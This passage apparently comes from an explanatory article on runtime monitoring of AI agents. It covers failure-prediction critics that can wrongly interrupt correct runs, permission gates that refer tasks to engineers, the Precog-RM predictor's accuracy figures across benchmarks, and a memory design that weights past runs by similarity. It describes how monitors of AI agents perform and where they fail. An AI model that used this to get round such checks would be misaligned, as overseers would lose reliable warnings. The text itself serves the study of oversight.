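The paper's examples show how an interruption can ruin a correct answer. In one, the agent had to give a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man". Without the critic, it immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". With the critic, three interruptions led it to answer in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. In one set of runs with Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, the critic turned 11 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes.

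The detector from the thousand-task example could also slightly lower the agent's success rate, even though it finds 90% of failures. Suppose an intervention repairs half of the failures it interrupts and ruins one in ten of the successes. The 18 correct alarms would save 9 tasks, while the 98 false alarms would ruin about 10.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure. The evaluation should also allow the same number of attempts with and without the alarm, because a retry can look useful even when the alarm is random. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 51% chance of at least one success in two independent attempts.

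A permission gate usually refers a task to a person, who is less likely than an automatic critic to confuse the agent. But that person can also reject a correct plan or replace a good command with a bad one. A direct test of a gate should therefore record the final outcome of each referred task.

### Recognising failure on an unseen task

Gill and colleagues report much better results than the early monitors achieved, even on tasks that their predictor hadn't seen in training. Their system, Precog-RM, learns from many tasks how to turn a run into a vector so that successes and failures of the same task lie far apart. For a new task, it averages the vectors of a few labelled successes and, separately, those of a few labelled failures. It then predicts the outcome of another run from the distance between that run's vector and each average.

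With four labelled successes and four labelled failures, the within-task AUROC for complete runs was 0.918 on τ²-bench. It was 0.876 on BFCLv3, which tests series of tool calls, and 0.784 on AgentClinic, where agents diagnose simulated patients. With one labelled success and one labelled failure, the figures were 0.871, 0.840 and 0.713, in the same order.

These results are consistent with the weak early signals, because Precog-RM had seen labelled runs of the same task and the figures are for finished runs. A version for unfinished runs could wait to make a prediction until its confidence reached a threshold. With the threshold at 90%, it stopped 45% of the τ²-bench runs early, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those. On AgentClinic, its early predictions were close to chance.

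Precog-RM performed worse on a new kind of work than on a new task of a familiar kind. The researchers also trained it without any runs from the test benchmark. The table compares the results with those from training on the test benchmark and from an untrained network, which had random weights but received the same labelled runs.

| Test benchmark | Trained on this benchmark | Trained only on others | Untrained |
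|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.923 | 0.763 to 0.816 | 0.829 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.879 | 0.745 to 0.777 | 0.807 |
| AgentClinic | 0.793 | 0.617 to 0.623 | 0.678 |

In every case, training only on other benchmarks gave worse results than not training at all. The network had learned which differences between runs mattered for one kind of work, and this apparently hid differences that mattered for another. If the invented team trained a similar network on its 600 runs, the network might do worse on migrations than an ordinary text embedding.

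Precog-RM also can't be used to decide whether to permit the first migration, because it needs labelled examples of successful and failed migrations. Suppose the team runs eight trial migrations on a copy of its database and four fail. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is then 16% to 84%, which is enough reason by itself to refer migrations to an engineer. Precog-RM could still help the team choose which later trial runs to check first.

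### Reusing experience from similar tasks

Some agents use similarity to decide how to apply their past experience, which is close to deciding how much of a record should count. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its past runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it can read similar runs directly or first turn them into one of three kinds of advice: patterns to imitate, an overall strategy, or warnings based on failures. It discards the advice afterwards so that a mistaken rule doesn't stay in memory.

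To choose among these four options, the agent looks up the most similar past tasks and compares how well each option worked. A past result has the weight

*w* = max(*s*, 0) · γ^*a*,

where *s* is its similarity to the new task, *a* is its age relative to the newest result retrieved, and γ is a number of at most 1 that reduces the weight of old results. Results with negative similarity don't count. Suppose warnings led to success on a task with similarity 0.8 and to failure on one with similarity 0.2. If both results are equally recent and there is no charge for producing the advice, the estimated reward for warnings is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

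With similarities of 0.08 and 0.02, the estimate would still be 0.8, although neither past task is similar to the new one. The method therefore uses this calculation only when the agent has what the paper calls a "trusted neighborhood" of past tasks, and otherwise uses a fallback rule.

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The design had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. With Llama 4 Scout on the household tasks, it succeeded on 54.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 41.6% for an agent that only retrieved similar past runs. These results compare whole memory designs, so they don't show how much the trusted neighborhood contributed. A bad match is also less serious in this design than in a permission gate, because it affects only which advice the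 agent receives.
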